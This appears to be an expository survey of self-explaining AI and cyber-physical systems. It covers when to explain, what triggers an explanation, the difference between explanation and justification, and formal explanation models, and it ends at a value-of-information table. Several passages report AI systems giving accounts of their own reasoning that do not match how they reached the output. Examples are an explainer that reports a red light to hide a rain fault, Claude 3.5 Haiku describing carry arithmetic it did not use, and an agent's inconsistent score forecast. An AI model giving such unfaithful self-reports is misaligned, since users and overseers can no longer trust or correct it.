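# When and how self-explaining AI systems should give explanations and justifications

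## What a self-explaining system is, and the moments at which it can explain

A self-explaining system is a machine or program that can generate explanations of its own behaviour while it runs and deliver them to the people or other machines that interact with it. In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed the field and found that most work concerns traffic and smart environments, such as networked homes. Much of this work has not gone beyond concepts and prototypes.

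A recurring scenario in this work comes from *Towards Formal Concepts for Explanation Timing and Justifications* (Bairy, Hagemann et al., 2022). An autonomous car is about to turn left at an intersection. The light is green and nothing blocks the turn, but the car stops because an emergency vehicle needs the road. The car's software has this reason available but must still determine whether and when to tell the passenger.

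According to Bairy and Fränzle's *Efficiently Explained* (2024), a passenger may disregard the message if it comes before she knows that an intersection lies ahead, which wastes the effort of taking it in. If the message comes even slightly late, or never, she will tend to look for the cause of the stop herself, which generally takes more effort than listening. So both speaking and staying silent add to her cognitive workload, the mental effort that the ride demands of her.

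### The parts of an explanation

The stop at the green light is the explanandum, the thing that needs explaining. The passenger is the addressee. The context is everything relevant to the exchange, including the intersection, the light, the siren she may hear, and the time left. The goal is what the explanation should achieve, which here might be to save her from having to work out the reason herself. Each of these can change independently. An engineer who asks about the same stop, for example, probably wants sensor readings. A failure to act can also be an explanandum, such as when the car doesn't move after the emergency vehicle has gone. The addressee need not be human either. A traffic-control system could give its reasons to nearby cars, which might then choose better routes.

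*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions of explanation and merges them. In the merged definition, an explanation is a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of the thing being explained (the explanandum), in a given context and with a given goal. The "someone" represents a target group, such as passengers or maintenance workers, and has the background knowledge and mental capacity typical of that group. The definition requires only a contribution to understanding because people often need several exchanges before they understand.

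Their definition of an explainable system distinguishes the system that explains from the system being explained. A system $S_E$, in its own context, has some means of explaining an explanandum of a system $S_X$, whose context may differ. The system is self-explaining exactly when $S_E = S_X$. Leue and colleagues illustrate the general case with a smart coffee machine. Bob tries several times to order a coffee and gives up. Later, an app on his phone notifies him that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. The app is $S_E$ and the coffee machine is $S_X$, so the machine is explainable but not self-explaining.

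That verdict depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Beyer and colleagues allow an external component to do the explaining because it then becomes a module of a larger system. If the app and the machine count as one smart home, the smart home explains itself. The distinction matters because a separate explaining component may have little access to what it explains.

In the same paper, Leue and colleagues also propose a stricter definition, which requires the information to be provably correct and measurably helpful. A false account would then not be an explanation. This definition makes sense as a target for builders, although Leue and colleagues grant that models of a system's surroundings can hardly be completely correct. The looser definition works better for studying existing systems, because researchers must be able to call something an explanation before asking whether it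 is true.

### Before, during and after

Leue and colleagues write $t_X$ for the time of the explanandum and $t_E$ for the time of the explanation. The explanation comes before the explanandum if $t_E < t_X$, at the same time if $t_E = t_X$, and afterward if $t_E > t_X$. If the explanandum is the car braking at the green light, a warning on the approach comes before it, a message as the car starts to brake coincides with it, and an answer to a puzzled passenger a minute later follows it.

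The choice of $t_X$ depends on what is being explained. The car may begin to slow a second or two after its planning software decides to stop. A message sent between the decision and the slowing falls under $t_E < t_X$ if the explanandum is the stop, but under $t_E > t_X$ if it is the decision to stop. The terms "pre-action" and "post-action" avoid this ambiguity because they specify that time is measured from the action. Writing $t_E = t_X$ is also an idealisation, because a stop lasts for some time.

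In their review, Beyer and colleagues divide explanation at runtime differently. Real-time explanation runs in parallel with the behaviour. Post-action explanation comes slightly later, while it is still of use to the addressee. Forensic explanation is a retrospective analysis, for example of a complex failure that no snapshot would reveal and that takes a long stretch of data to work out. The last two both have $t_E > t_X$, but a passenger can use a post-action explanation during the ride, while a forensic one mostly serves investigators. The division has no name for the warning before the stop, even though Beyer and colleagues expect a fully self-explaining system to cover its future behaviour as well.

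A third vocabulary comes from research on business software. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) is about autonomous business processes, which are workflows that run with little or no human intervention. It uses "ex-ante" for explanations given before execution, including those that help people validate a model before anyone deploys it. Explanations for validation can come months earlier than a warning on the approach to an intersection.

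| | Before | During | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leue and colleagues, relative to the explanandum | ante-hoc | no special term | post-hoc |
| Beyer and colleagues, relative to the behaviour | no special term | real-time | post-action, forensic |
| Fettke and colleagues, relative to the run of the system | ex-ante | run-time | post-hoc |

"Post-hoc" is the most confusing term because it has a second meaning unrelated to timing. In explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI models understandable, a post-hoc method analyses a model from outside instead of relying on a structure that people can read directly. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) treats all explanation as post-hoc interpretability, in contrast to making decisions that are easier to understand in the first place. A post-hoc method can therefore produce a pre-action explanation, as when a car runs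 an outside analysis of its planned stop and shows the result before it brakes.

The word also blurs the difference between when a system generates an explanation and when it shows it. Fettke and colleagues give each explanation a generation time and treat its presentation separately. A system may have reason to show an explanation before it has finished generating it, or to hold a finished one until later. *Optimal Explanation Generation Using Attention Distribution Model* (Bairy and Fränzle, 2023) describes a car that detects a hazard ahead and begins to slow down before its sensors can tell whether the hazard is a cyclist or a deer. The car can tell the passenger right away that there is a hazard, which may help her or may set her searching for what it is. Or it can wait until it has identified the hazard, but she may already have begun to search by then. In the green-light case, the reason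 is complete early and the best moment to show it comes later.

The distinction between when a system composes an explanation and when it shows it also matters after the system has acted. A system might record its reasons as it acts and show them an hour later on request, or it might compose them only when someone asks. The reader sees a post-action explanation in both cases, but the second is a reconstruction and can more easily differ from what happened.

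### What sets an explanation off

A trigger is whatever causes a system to give an explanation. The simplest is continuous output, in which the system explains all the time or on a fixed schedule. An explanation is then always available, but Beyer and colleagues warn that people may overlook the important parts because there is so much output.

A request filters better, since people ask when they fail to understand. It can lead to a single answer or to a conversation. It also puts the burden on the addressee, who has to notice that something needs explaining and have time to ask. Leue and colleagues contrast two road users who deal with a traffic management system. Bob, who drives an emergency vehicle towards an intersection he cannot see clearly, asks for a safe way through and receives a route with live images. Alice, a passenger in an autonomous car, hears of roadworks and a change of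 route without having asked, before she could notice the problem herself. A purely request-driven system would have served Bob and left Alice to wonder. (By the review's standard such a system is only ready for self-explanation, because it cannot recognise by itself that an explanation is due.)

The third trigger is a detected event, typically an anomaly in the system's inputs or behaviour. This suits faults, but it fits the stop at the green light less well, because the car is working as designed and a fault detector would find nothing wrong. The stop is unusual from the passenger's point of view. *Explainability in Automated Driving* traces the need for explanation to mismatches in which the vehicle's behaviour contradicts what the driver expects of it, or something in the scene falls outside what the driver expects of the world. To detect either kind of mismatch, a system needs some model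 of the person's expectations as well as a model of itself.

Calculated benefit goes further in that direction. The system estimates the effort an explanation would demand of the addressee and the drawbacks of staying silent, and explains only when that is the lesser burden. Its decisions can only be as sound as these estimates. Bairy and Fränzle have worked this out for the green light. Such a trigger can also withhold an explanation altogether, for instance from a passenger who has seen the car give way many times or has already spotted the ambulance.

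### Explanation, justification and faithfulness

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes explanations from justifications, which show why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. When a car stops, "I stopped because an emergency vehicle is crossing" explains its behaviour, while "Drivers must give way to emergency vehicles" justifies stopping, whatever computation led the car to brake.

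The difference is clearest for people subject to a decision. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that these people want to know both how an outcome came about and why it is right, and that technical methods mostly address the first question. They use "justification" to mean the norms and values behind a system's deployment, as distinct from text that merely rationalises a single output. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, makes a related argument about credit scoring, using a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. One of his examples is a report that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards a rejection. The report describes the system's internal logic, but whether a lender may hold age against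 an applicant is a matter for law and policy. The applicant's best use of the report may be to challenge the decision.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI*, imagine a faulty car that stops whenever it rains. A second model, trained to explain the first, has learned which explanations users prefer. Passengers would rather hear about a red light than about rain, so it reports a red light. This explanation is unfaithful, and it hides the fault from the people who could have it repaired. If the light happens to be red, the explanation justifies stopping but still does not describe why the car stopped.

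Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports on how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. Tracing the model's internal activity revealed parallel paths, one that computes the rough size of the sum and another that determines its last digit, which combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This is a valid justification, since anyone who follows the steps will confirm that 95 is correct, but it is not how the model computed the sum. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from texts written by people but had to develop its own way of doing it. The tracing method captures only a fraction of what goes on inside the model, so this description of the two paths may be incomplete.

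Which property matters depends on the person's goal. Someone checking the sum needs only the justification, but a person deciding whether to rely on the car in the next downpour needs to know what makes it stop.

### Whether feature weights count

Beyer and colleagues define self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. An explanation must contain the important features, at least one reason, and the steps that shaped the behaviour, in a form like "A occurred because of B, C and D". They exclude systems that rely on LIME or SHAP, two of the best known of the many tools that explain AI models by listing inputs with a weight for each. LIME varies the inputs around a single decision and fits a simple model to the changes, while SHAP uses a formula from cooperative game theory to divide credit for the result among the inputs. The resulting ranking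 supplies the features but not the reasons or the steps. Similarly, a heatmap over a medical scan marks the pixels that counted, but a doctor still has to work out why they point to the diagnosis.

Others define self-explaining systems more broadly. Fettke and colleagues list feature attribution among the ways to generate an explanation. In their worked example, an AI agent that scores suppliers gives one firm 4.05 out of 10. It explains the low score with weights, short reasons such as a missing security certificate, and a forecast that fixing compliance would raise the total to 6.3. But the agent's instructions make compliance a quarter of the score, and full marks for compliance would raise the total only to 5.8, which shows that a readable explanation with numbers can still be unfaithful. In a set of slides, the car-parts maker Valeo (2025) applies "self-explainable" to models that learn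 jointly to drive and to describe their driving, and notes that these descriptions may also be unfaithful.

Leue and colleagues instead define an explanation by its effect on the addressee and leave its content open. A table of weights may well help an engineer understand a model. If it does, it is an explanation for engineers, but it may not be one for a loan applicant.

The stricter rule also has a gap, because it does not require an explanation to match what produced the output. One system that Beyer and colleagues accept as self-explaining is a language model that labels web addresses as safe or as phishing and justifies each label in up to forty words. Its justifications have the required form, with features, reasons and an outcome, but the definition would accept them even if they did not match what produced the label. Despite what it leaves out, a SHAP ranking is at least calculated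 from the model's actual outputs.

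## Formal work on what explanations are built from

An explanation model is the internal representation from which a system derives its explanations. It can be a log of the rules a program applied, a state machine, a tree of goals or a set of learned concepts. A system cannot explain anything its explanation model leaves out. The builders of medical expert systems, which applied rules collected from specialists, encountered this problem in the 1970s and early 1980s.

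### Rule traces and the reasons behind the rules

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford, advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. One of its rules was that if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. To identify an organism, MYCIN looked up the rules that could identify it and tried to establish their conditions by using other rules or asking the physician. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the record MYCIN kept of this search. It was a tree of goals that listed, for each goal, the rules MYCIN had tried and why any of them had failed.

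The physician could move up this tree with the command WHY and down it with HOW. In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply. The organism is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not start in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves up a level and shows that knowing the family will help to identify the organism. When the physician uses HOW to ask about the oxygen finding, MYCIN prints the rule that produced it. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician answered.

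These explanations are faithful because they cite the rules that MYCIN ran, but they are little help to someone who doubts a rule. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses MYCIN's rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the program does not contain this reason. A physician whose seven-year-old patient badly needs tetracycline could not learn from MYCIN what harm the drug might do.

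Clancey noticed a second gap when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. MYCIN established that an infection was meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial, because the person who wrote the rule had put the conditions in that order. That person may have had a good reason, but the program did not contain it. When several rules were relevant to the same issue, MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them. A student who asked why one question came before another might therefore be looking for a medical strategy that did not exist.

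Swartout found the same problem in a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. If a patient's blood calcium was above 10, the program's trace reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but could not explain why calcium matters. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* argues that programmers need this knowledge only while they write the program, which then runs without it, much as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does. Storing ready-made justifications as text is a poor remedy, because someone can change the code and forget to update the text.

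Swartout's XPLAIN used a second program to write the digitalis advisor and record how it did so. This program started from a causal model of the medical facts. Low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make parts of the heart other than its normal pacemaker more likely to take over its rhythm, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation. The program also had general principles for acting on such facts, such as giving less of a drug to patients with a finding that makes its dangerous effects more likely.

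To write the part of the advisor that anticipates poisoning, XPLAIN searched the causal model for findings that fit the principle. Low potassium and high calcium both fit. For each, XPLAIN wrote steps that check for the finding and reduce the dose if it is present, and it stored these steps in a tree below the goal they served. When the finished advisor asked for a potassium level and the physician typed "why?", XPLAIN went back to the goal and the principle. It printed that it was anticipating digitalis toxicity and that it reduces the dose when potassium is low because low potassium and digitalis both have the effect on heart rhythm described above. When the advisor then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter explanation that mentioned the analogy with potassium.

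XPLAIN printed a justification that was also faithful in an important sense, because the principle it showed the physician was the one that had generated the code. But the principle only supports a lower dose and doesn't explain why the program uses 0.75 instead of, say, 0.8. The method also requires someone who can state the principles, and Clancey reports that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively.

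### State machines and causal diagrams

Control software for vehicles and machines often starts from a formal specification, so some of its design knowledge is already computer-readable. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (Schwammberger and Klös, 2022) proposes extracting explanations from timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A timed automaton changes state only when a condition, called a guard, holds, and it may perform an action as it does so.

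Their example is a controller for cars that turn at an intersection. Each car broadcasts a priority, which starts at zero for ordinary cars and grows while the car waits. An approaching car may prepare to turn if it has the highest priority and no other car's path conflicts with its own. Once the turn is pending, the car gives it up only if another car's priority exceeds its own by at least a constant $s$. Emergency vehicles start with a much higher priority, so they are the ones that can interrupt a pending turn.

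The extraction pairs each action with its reasons, which are the guards on its transition and any time limits on the state the transition leaves. A backward search through the automaton collects all the reasons that could lead to an action into a causal diagram, in this case a tree. Designers prune the tree for each type of addressee. For a passenger, Schwammberger and Klös drop internal counters and invisible actions such as broadcasting the priority, which leaves only starting the turn and aborting it. An expert then adds information the automaton lacks, for example that a priority higher by $s$ stands for an emergency vehicle's right of way.

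In that last step, an expert adds by hand the kind of information that XPLAIN kept automatically. Like the 0.75 in the digitalis program, the constant $s$ is a number whose purpose the code no longer shows. Swartout's objection to stored text applies to the expert's note about $s$, since an engineer could change what $s$ does without updating the note. Schwammberger and Klös suggest that software might eventually extract such notes from formalised requirements or traffic rules, which would help, but they have not implemented this.

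A causal diagram can also go out of date while the system runs. In *A vision about dynamic updates of causal diagrams for self-explainability*, Schwammberger (2021) had already proposed diagrams that change during operation. Schwammberger and Klös write that a diagram may need updating when the system gets new software, when the diagram yields no explanation for a situation, when a passenger wants more detail, or when a passenger has seen a situation often enough to need less. They leave the updating itself to future work. Akbari and Drechsler (2026) write in *On the Origins of Self-Explainability in Cyber-Physical Systems* that frequent updates at runtime remain a challenge.

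The diagram contains only possible reasons, so the system also needs a record of what happened. In *Towards Self-Explaining Digital Systems*, Drechsler, Lüth and colleagues propose a software layer that monitors a machine and links each event to the earlier events that caused it. To save space, the layer would store descriptions such as "motor turns forward with high speed" instead of the exact values of all the signals. Memory still runs out eventually, so the layer must delete the oldest links. It can then show which state led to an action, but not how the machine got into that state.

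Even a full record may not single out one cause. Suppose the car is still approaching the intersection when it detects a conflicting path and receives a higher priority at the same moment. Either would have made it drop the plan to turn. By the simplest test, an event is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Neither event passes, because the other would have been enough. Theories of actual causality, mainly due to Halpern and Pearl, handle such cases by letting us hold some other facts fixed, or change them, when we apply the test. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies this framework to physical machines. Earlier work had used it to derive explanations only for simpler systems such as image classifiers.

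### Goals and beliefs

State machines represent the conditions for an action well, but not its purpose. In a goal tree, high-level goals branch into subgoals and then actions, so a system can explain an action by moving up to the goal it serves. *Modeling and Reasoning about Explanation Requirements using Goal Models*, by Liaskos, Mylopoulos and colleagues, gives the example of a car that heads for the highway because its goal is to be in Pittsburgh by 6 pm. The paper also adds links for the order in which things must happen. These links support a different kind of explanation, in which the car entered the highway because doing so lets it drive towards Pittsburgh.

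Their main example is a meeting scheduler, which handles missing reasons unusually well. Someone asks why the organiser phoned a participant instead of checking his calendar. If the participant keeps no calendar, phoning was the only option left. If he does keep one and the person who requested the meeting prioritised inclusivity over speed, the explanation is that phoning is assumed to be more inclusive. If she gave no guidance, or conflicting guidance, the scheduler reports that it has no conclusive explanation. Writing out these cases also shows designers what to record. For example, the scheduler can explain why Anita is on the list only if it asked for a reason when someone added her.

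Belief-desire-intention (BDI) models add beliefs, which are what the system takes to be true. Desires are the states it would like to bring about, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) uses intentions to explain the actions of an autonomous vehicle that is about to change lanes when another car merges from the left. Beliefs are particularly useful for explaining mistakes. In an example from *Explain It for Safety*, by Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues, a car will not move aside for another because it wrongly believes that the edge of its lane is slippery. Explaining the refusal by this belief gives the other car the information it needs to correct the mistake.

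The stop at the green light shows how much the choice of model matters. Suppose the autonomous car has priority 3, $s$ is 5, and the car is about to turn left when it receives a broadcast with priority 10. The derivation from the automaton goes as follows:

1. The car's log shows the action "abort" in the state "manoeuvre pending".
2. The diagram gives the reason for this action in this state: the other priority is at least the car's own plus $s$.
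3. The logged values satisfy it, since 10 is at least 3 + 5.
4. With the expert's note, this becomes "I called off the turn because an emergency vehicle has right of way."

A goal tree for the same car might have "reach the destination lawfully" at the top, with the subgoals "turn left" and "give way to emergency vehicles" below it. The action "wait" is under the second subgoal and depends on the belief that an emergency vehicle is coming. Moving up the tree from "wait" gives the explanation "I am waiting so that an emergency vehicle can pass."

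The two sentences sound alike but support different follow-up questions. The automaton can show that the car would have gone ahead with a broadcast priority of 7, which an engineer can use and check. The goal tree has no threshold, but it shows that the goal of turning left is still open, so the passenger can expect the car to turn once the road is clear. The goal of giving way is there both before and after the stop, so the belief has to explain why the car stopped at that particular second.

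### Explanation as a change in what the addressee knows

So far the addressee has mattered only as a reason to prune the model. Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler (2022), in *Self-Explanation in Systems of Systems*, make her part of the definition. In the version restated by Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, the addressee $A$ has a model $M_A$ of how the system behaves and beliefs $B_A$ about the current situation. She observes something, $T$, that these do not account for. An explanation is information $X$ that fills the gap:

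$$M_A, B_A + X \models T$$

The symbol $\models$ means that the left side logically implies the right side. In the example, $T$ is the stop. If the passenger knows that cars must give way to emergency vehicles but has not thought about other traffic, it is enough to add that an emergency vehicle is coming. A child who does not know the rule must also be told it. If the passenger firmly believes that no other vehicle is near, the new fact contradicts that belief, so $X$ has to overwrite it. The formula for this case replaces $+$ with $\oplus$, and Dominik and Drechsler call the result a counterfactual explanation because the passenger had assumed a situation with a different outcome.

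Unlike the earlier models, this captures the fact that the same sentence can explain the stop to one person and not to another. But the formula alone allows too much. It accepts $X = T$, which amounts to "the car stopped because it stopped". It also accepts a false $X$, since a passenger who is told that the light was red can derive the stop even if it wasn't. So the formula tests whether an explanation would satisfy the addressee, and something else has to ensure that it is faithful.

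In *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026) draw the explanation from the explaining system's own assumptions. In their example, a wind park sends commands to a turbine. The park has a simplified model of the turbine, while the turbine has a model of itself and a list of assumptions about conditions such as wind speed and battery power. The turbine might slow down because the wind is too strong, even though the park ordered normal operation.

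The algorithm writes both models and all the assumptions as one logical formula, adds the requirement that both models end in the same state, and passes it to a solver. The solver finds a contradiction and returns a set of statements that cannot all be true. The algorithm removes the turbine assumption with the highest weight in that set and runs the solver again, repeating this until no contradiction remains. The removed assumptions are the explanation. In this example, the explanation would be the strong wind, because without it the turbine would have done what the park expected.

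Alkhiyami and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal set of such assumptions, but their algorithm does not always find one. Suppose assumptions $a$ and $b$ together cause one contradiction, and $b$ and $c$ together cause another. Removing $b$ alone would resolve both. If $a$ has the highest weight, the algorithm removes $a$ first and then has to remove $b$ or $c$. The explanation could then include both $a$ and $b$, which is not minimal. They acknowledge that the method is greedy and that several minimal explanations may exist.

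It is harder for a system to learn what a person knows. Engineers have access to a wind park's model of a turbine, but not to a passenger's mental model of a car. In *Providing personalized Explanations* (2023), the explaining agent updates its beliefs about the listener after each explanation, based on whether the listener reports understanding it. This suits a conversation better than a car's sudden stop, when there may be time for only one explanation.

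### Neural networks that explain themselves

All these models rely on structure that people wrote down. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, tried to have a network learn a readable structure of its own. In its simplest form the prediction is a weighted sum:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h_i(x)$ is how strongly concept $i$ is present in it, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the weight of that concept. A network computes the weights separately for each input, whereas an ordinary linear model has fixed weights.

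Suppose such a network decides whether a car should give way, and the car stops if the score is above 1. There are three concepts: a siren (0.9), flashing lights (0.5) and an empty crossing (0.8). For this input the weights are 2, 1 and −0.5. The score is

$$2 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.8 + 0.5 - 0.4 = 1.9$$

so the car stops, and the explanation is that the siren contributed most. On a noisy street the concepts might be 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 and the weights 0.5, 3 and −0.5. The score is again 1.9, but now the lights account for most of it.

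Without further restrictions the formula would be empty. Any function at all fits it, with a single concept that always equals 1 and a weight equal to $f(x)$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require the weights to be stable for similar inputs. By the product rule, the gradient of the prediction has two parts:

$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, \nabla h_i(x) + \sum_i h_i(x)\, \nabla \theta_i(x)$$

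When the input changes, the network's output changes partly because the concepts change and partly because the weights change. Training penalises the part due to the weights, so close to any given input the network behaves almost like a linear model with the weights it reports.

The arithmetic in such an explanation is exact, because the network computes its output from these terms. The concepts are the weak point. The network learns them, and people work out what each one means by looking at the training examples that activate it most, so the labels "siren" and "lights" in the example above are in effect guesses. (Swartout had noted that traces were readable only if programmers chose meaningful variable names, and here nobody chose the names.) *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, 2019) also showed that small changes to inputs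 could change the explanation considerably while leaving the prediction the same. The penalty keeps the weights stable but does not stabilize the concepts.

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in a 2020 paper of that name, rely on people to label the concepts. The network first predicts these concepts, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then predicts the severity of arthritis from them alone. A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly reported a bone spur can correct it, and the prediction changes accordingly. This is an advantage over a list of weights, which gives her nothing to correct. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) reduces the main drawback, the work of labeling, by having a language model suggest the concepts and a model trained on images and text score them.

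A network trained with concept labels may not use the concepts as people do. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that the parts of an image that influenced a predicted concept often had little to do with the concept's meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) reported that concept scores can also carry extra information. A bone-spur score of 0.83 instead of 0.79 may give the next stage information about the image that has nothing to do with bone spurs. An explanation in terms of bone spurs would then be partly unfaithful, even though the model uses that score to make its prediction.

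### Must explanations be provably correct?

Some researchers who work on specified systems demand much more than that. Schwammberger, in *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness*, calls an explanation correct if one can deduce it from provably correct models of the system and descriptions of its environment. The stricter definition by Leue and colleagues has a similar requirement. Schwammberger argues that engineers who write explanations by hand will make mistakes, that formal explanations avoid the ambiguity of ordinary language, and that courts and regulators need explanations they can verify.

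Controllers with a specification can come close to meeting this demand. Dominik and Drechsler derive explanations from scenarios that state what a system should do under given conditions. To explain an event, their method finds the scenarios with that outcome whose conditions best match what happened, and reports those conditions. They apply it to a simulated processor, which raises an error when a program stores a number at memory address 34 but not when the same program uses address 24. According to the specification, this error occurs when a store instruction of this type uses an address that is not divisible by four, and 34 is not. This is about as good as an explanation can get, since it is short, exact and easy to check, and it shows the programmer what to change.

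However, the method deduces its explanation from the specification. If the processor had a bug and raised the error for some other reason, the method could produce the same explanation, which would then describe only what should have happened. Dominik and Drechsler therefore require the implementation to stay close to the specification. Akbari and Drechsler make this point more generally, describing explanations from models as highly faithful "with respect to the model".

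Proof can help to close this gap, and it can continue after the product ships. Drechsler and colleagues continue verification on the running device, where many settings that were open at design time are fixed. For a smart-home controller with one light sensor and one light, this cut the number of states to consider from $2^{33}$ to $2^9$. In further experiments on a realistic embedded device, they proved properties that they had been unable to prove in full generality beforehand. These proofs took from under a second to seven minutes.

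Drechsler and colleagues point out that training adjusts a neural network's weights until the output looks right, rather than deriving them from a specification. Elimelech and colleagues conclude that full verification before deployment is impossible for systems that rely on such learned components, and that some failures, meaning behaviour that violates the specification, are inevitable. This is a problem for the demand for proof, because a model that provably satisfies the specification contains no path to a failure from which to deduce an explanation. Yet failures are among the events that most need explaining. Elimelech and colleagues instead search for actual causes, using one algorithm that favours the best explanation and another that favours speed. They test both on a car that a neural network steers away from collisions.

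Explanations learned from data can be produced where no model exists, but they have the opposite weakness. Akbari and Drechsler judge them strong in situations like those in the data but fragile in rare ones. One project they review used decision trees to explain the behaviour of a forklift's positioning system. The trees consistently identified the influential factors, but the dataset was small and there were few test conditions.

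Open environments limit what can be proved about an explanation, even when the controller is fully specified. In the green-light example, one can prove from the controller that a broadcast with priority 10 makes the car abort its turn, but not that the broadcast came from an ambulance, since another car might send the wrong priority by mistake or on purpose. The proven explanation is "I called off the turn because I received a priority of at least 8". The passenger instead hears that an emergency vehicle has right of way, which is useful to her but goes beyond what has been proved.

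Schwammberger defends the demand but agrees that logic alone cannot fully validate an explanation. She would establish that an explanation is correct before testing whether it helps people. She recommends starting with specific applications and a fixed set of addressees, and lists probabilistic AI as an open challenge. Where a system's own model is incomplete, another system might supply what is missing. Schwammberger and Klös add that models with errors can still be useful, because a wrong explanation can lead engineers to the error in the model, and a missing one can reveal that the system has encountered something new.

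These replies are reasonable for engineers, who can investigate a missing explanation, but less so for a passenger, who gets no explanation when the car does something its designers did not foresee. A weaker demand seems more practical for systems that combine specified and learned parts. The system could prove that its action follows from the controller's inputs, and present those inputs as what the sensors or radio reported. "I stopped because I received an emergency signal" is hardly longer than the usual explanation, and it remains true even if the signal was false.

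## Formal work on choosing the moment to explain

A system with a true and relevant explanation still has to decide whether to give it now, later or not at all. Two groups of researchers have developed methods for calculating this. One method compares the system's current plan with what the person probably expects, and gives an explanation when the two differ greatly. The other forecasts the person's mental workload second by second and gives the explanation at the moment that should keep the workload lowest.

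### Explaining when expectations drift apart

*Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) develops the first method for a game in which drones help a person find buried treasure. The person moves through a maze one square at a time and can dig wherever she stands. The drones fly over the maze with unreliable treasure detectors and update a map of the chance of treasure at each location. The system uses this map to recommend a path. New readings can change the recommendation abruptly, and the person may then ignore it. The paper uses "justification" more narrowly than usual, to mean an explanation that the system gives at such a moment to convince her.

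This work starts from value of information, a theory that usually helps a machine decide whether asking a person a question is worth the interruption. Here the machine already has the information, and the person must stop what she is doing to read it. People also respond less over time to frequent messages.

The method measures two kinds of mismatch. The first is the difference in expected reward:

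$$D = \left| E_{\pi^*,s}(R) - E_{\hat\pi^*,s}(\hat R) \right|$$

Here $s$ is the person's current situation, $\pi^*$ is the plan the system recommends, and $R$ is the system's estimate of the rewards. The symbols with hats stand for her own plan and idea of the rewards. So $D$ compares the system's estimate of what she would gain by following its advice with what she expects to gain by following her own plan.

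$D$ can be zero when the two plans have nothing in common. She may believe that a spot to the east has a 60 per cent chance of holding treasure, while the drones now give the same chance to a spot in the north. The second measure therefore compares the paths:

$$T = \sum_{s' \in \psi \oplus \hat\psi} \delta^{\,d(s',s)}$$

The recommended path is $\psi$, her expected path is $\hat\psi$, and $\psi \oplus \hat\psi$ is the set of squares that lie on only one of them. Each such square adds $\delta^d$, where $\delta$ is below 1 and $d$ is the square's distance from her, so nearby differences count for more. This weighting is based on earlier studies, which found that people care more about actions close to them.

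The value of a justification $J$ is the largest of three weighted terms, and the system gives the justification only if this value exceeds its cost $C(J)$:

$$V(J) = \max\{\alpha D,\ \beta T,\ \gamma D + \kappa T\}, \qquad V(J) - C(J) > 0$$

Designers tune the four weights and the cost for each task.

The numbers in this example are invented. The person expects to walk three squares east and then dig. Let $\delta = 0.5$, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 1.5$, $\kappa = 0.8$ and $C(J) = 1$. If the system sends her three squares north instead, six squares lie on only one of the two paths, two each at distances 1, 2 and 3, so $T = 2 \times (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 1.75$. The table adds three other changes.

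| New recommendation | $D$ | $T$ | $\alpha D$ | $\beta T$ | $\gamma D + \kappa T$ | $V - C$ | Justify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three squares north | 0.10 | 1.75 | 0.20 | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | yes |
| Two squares east, then one north | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.42 | −0.58 | no |
| One square east, then two north | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.37 | 0.37 | yes |
| Same path, much better odds | 0.55 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.10 | yes |

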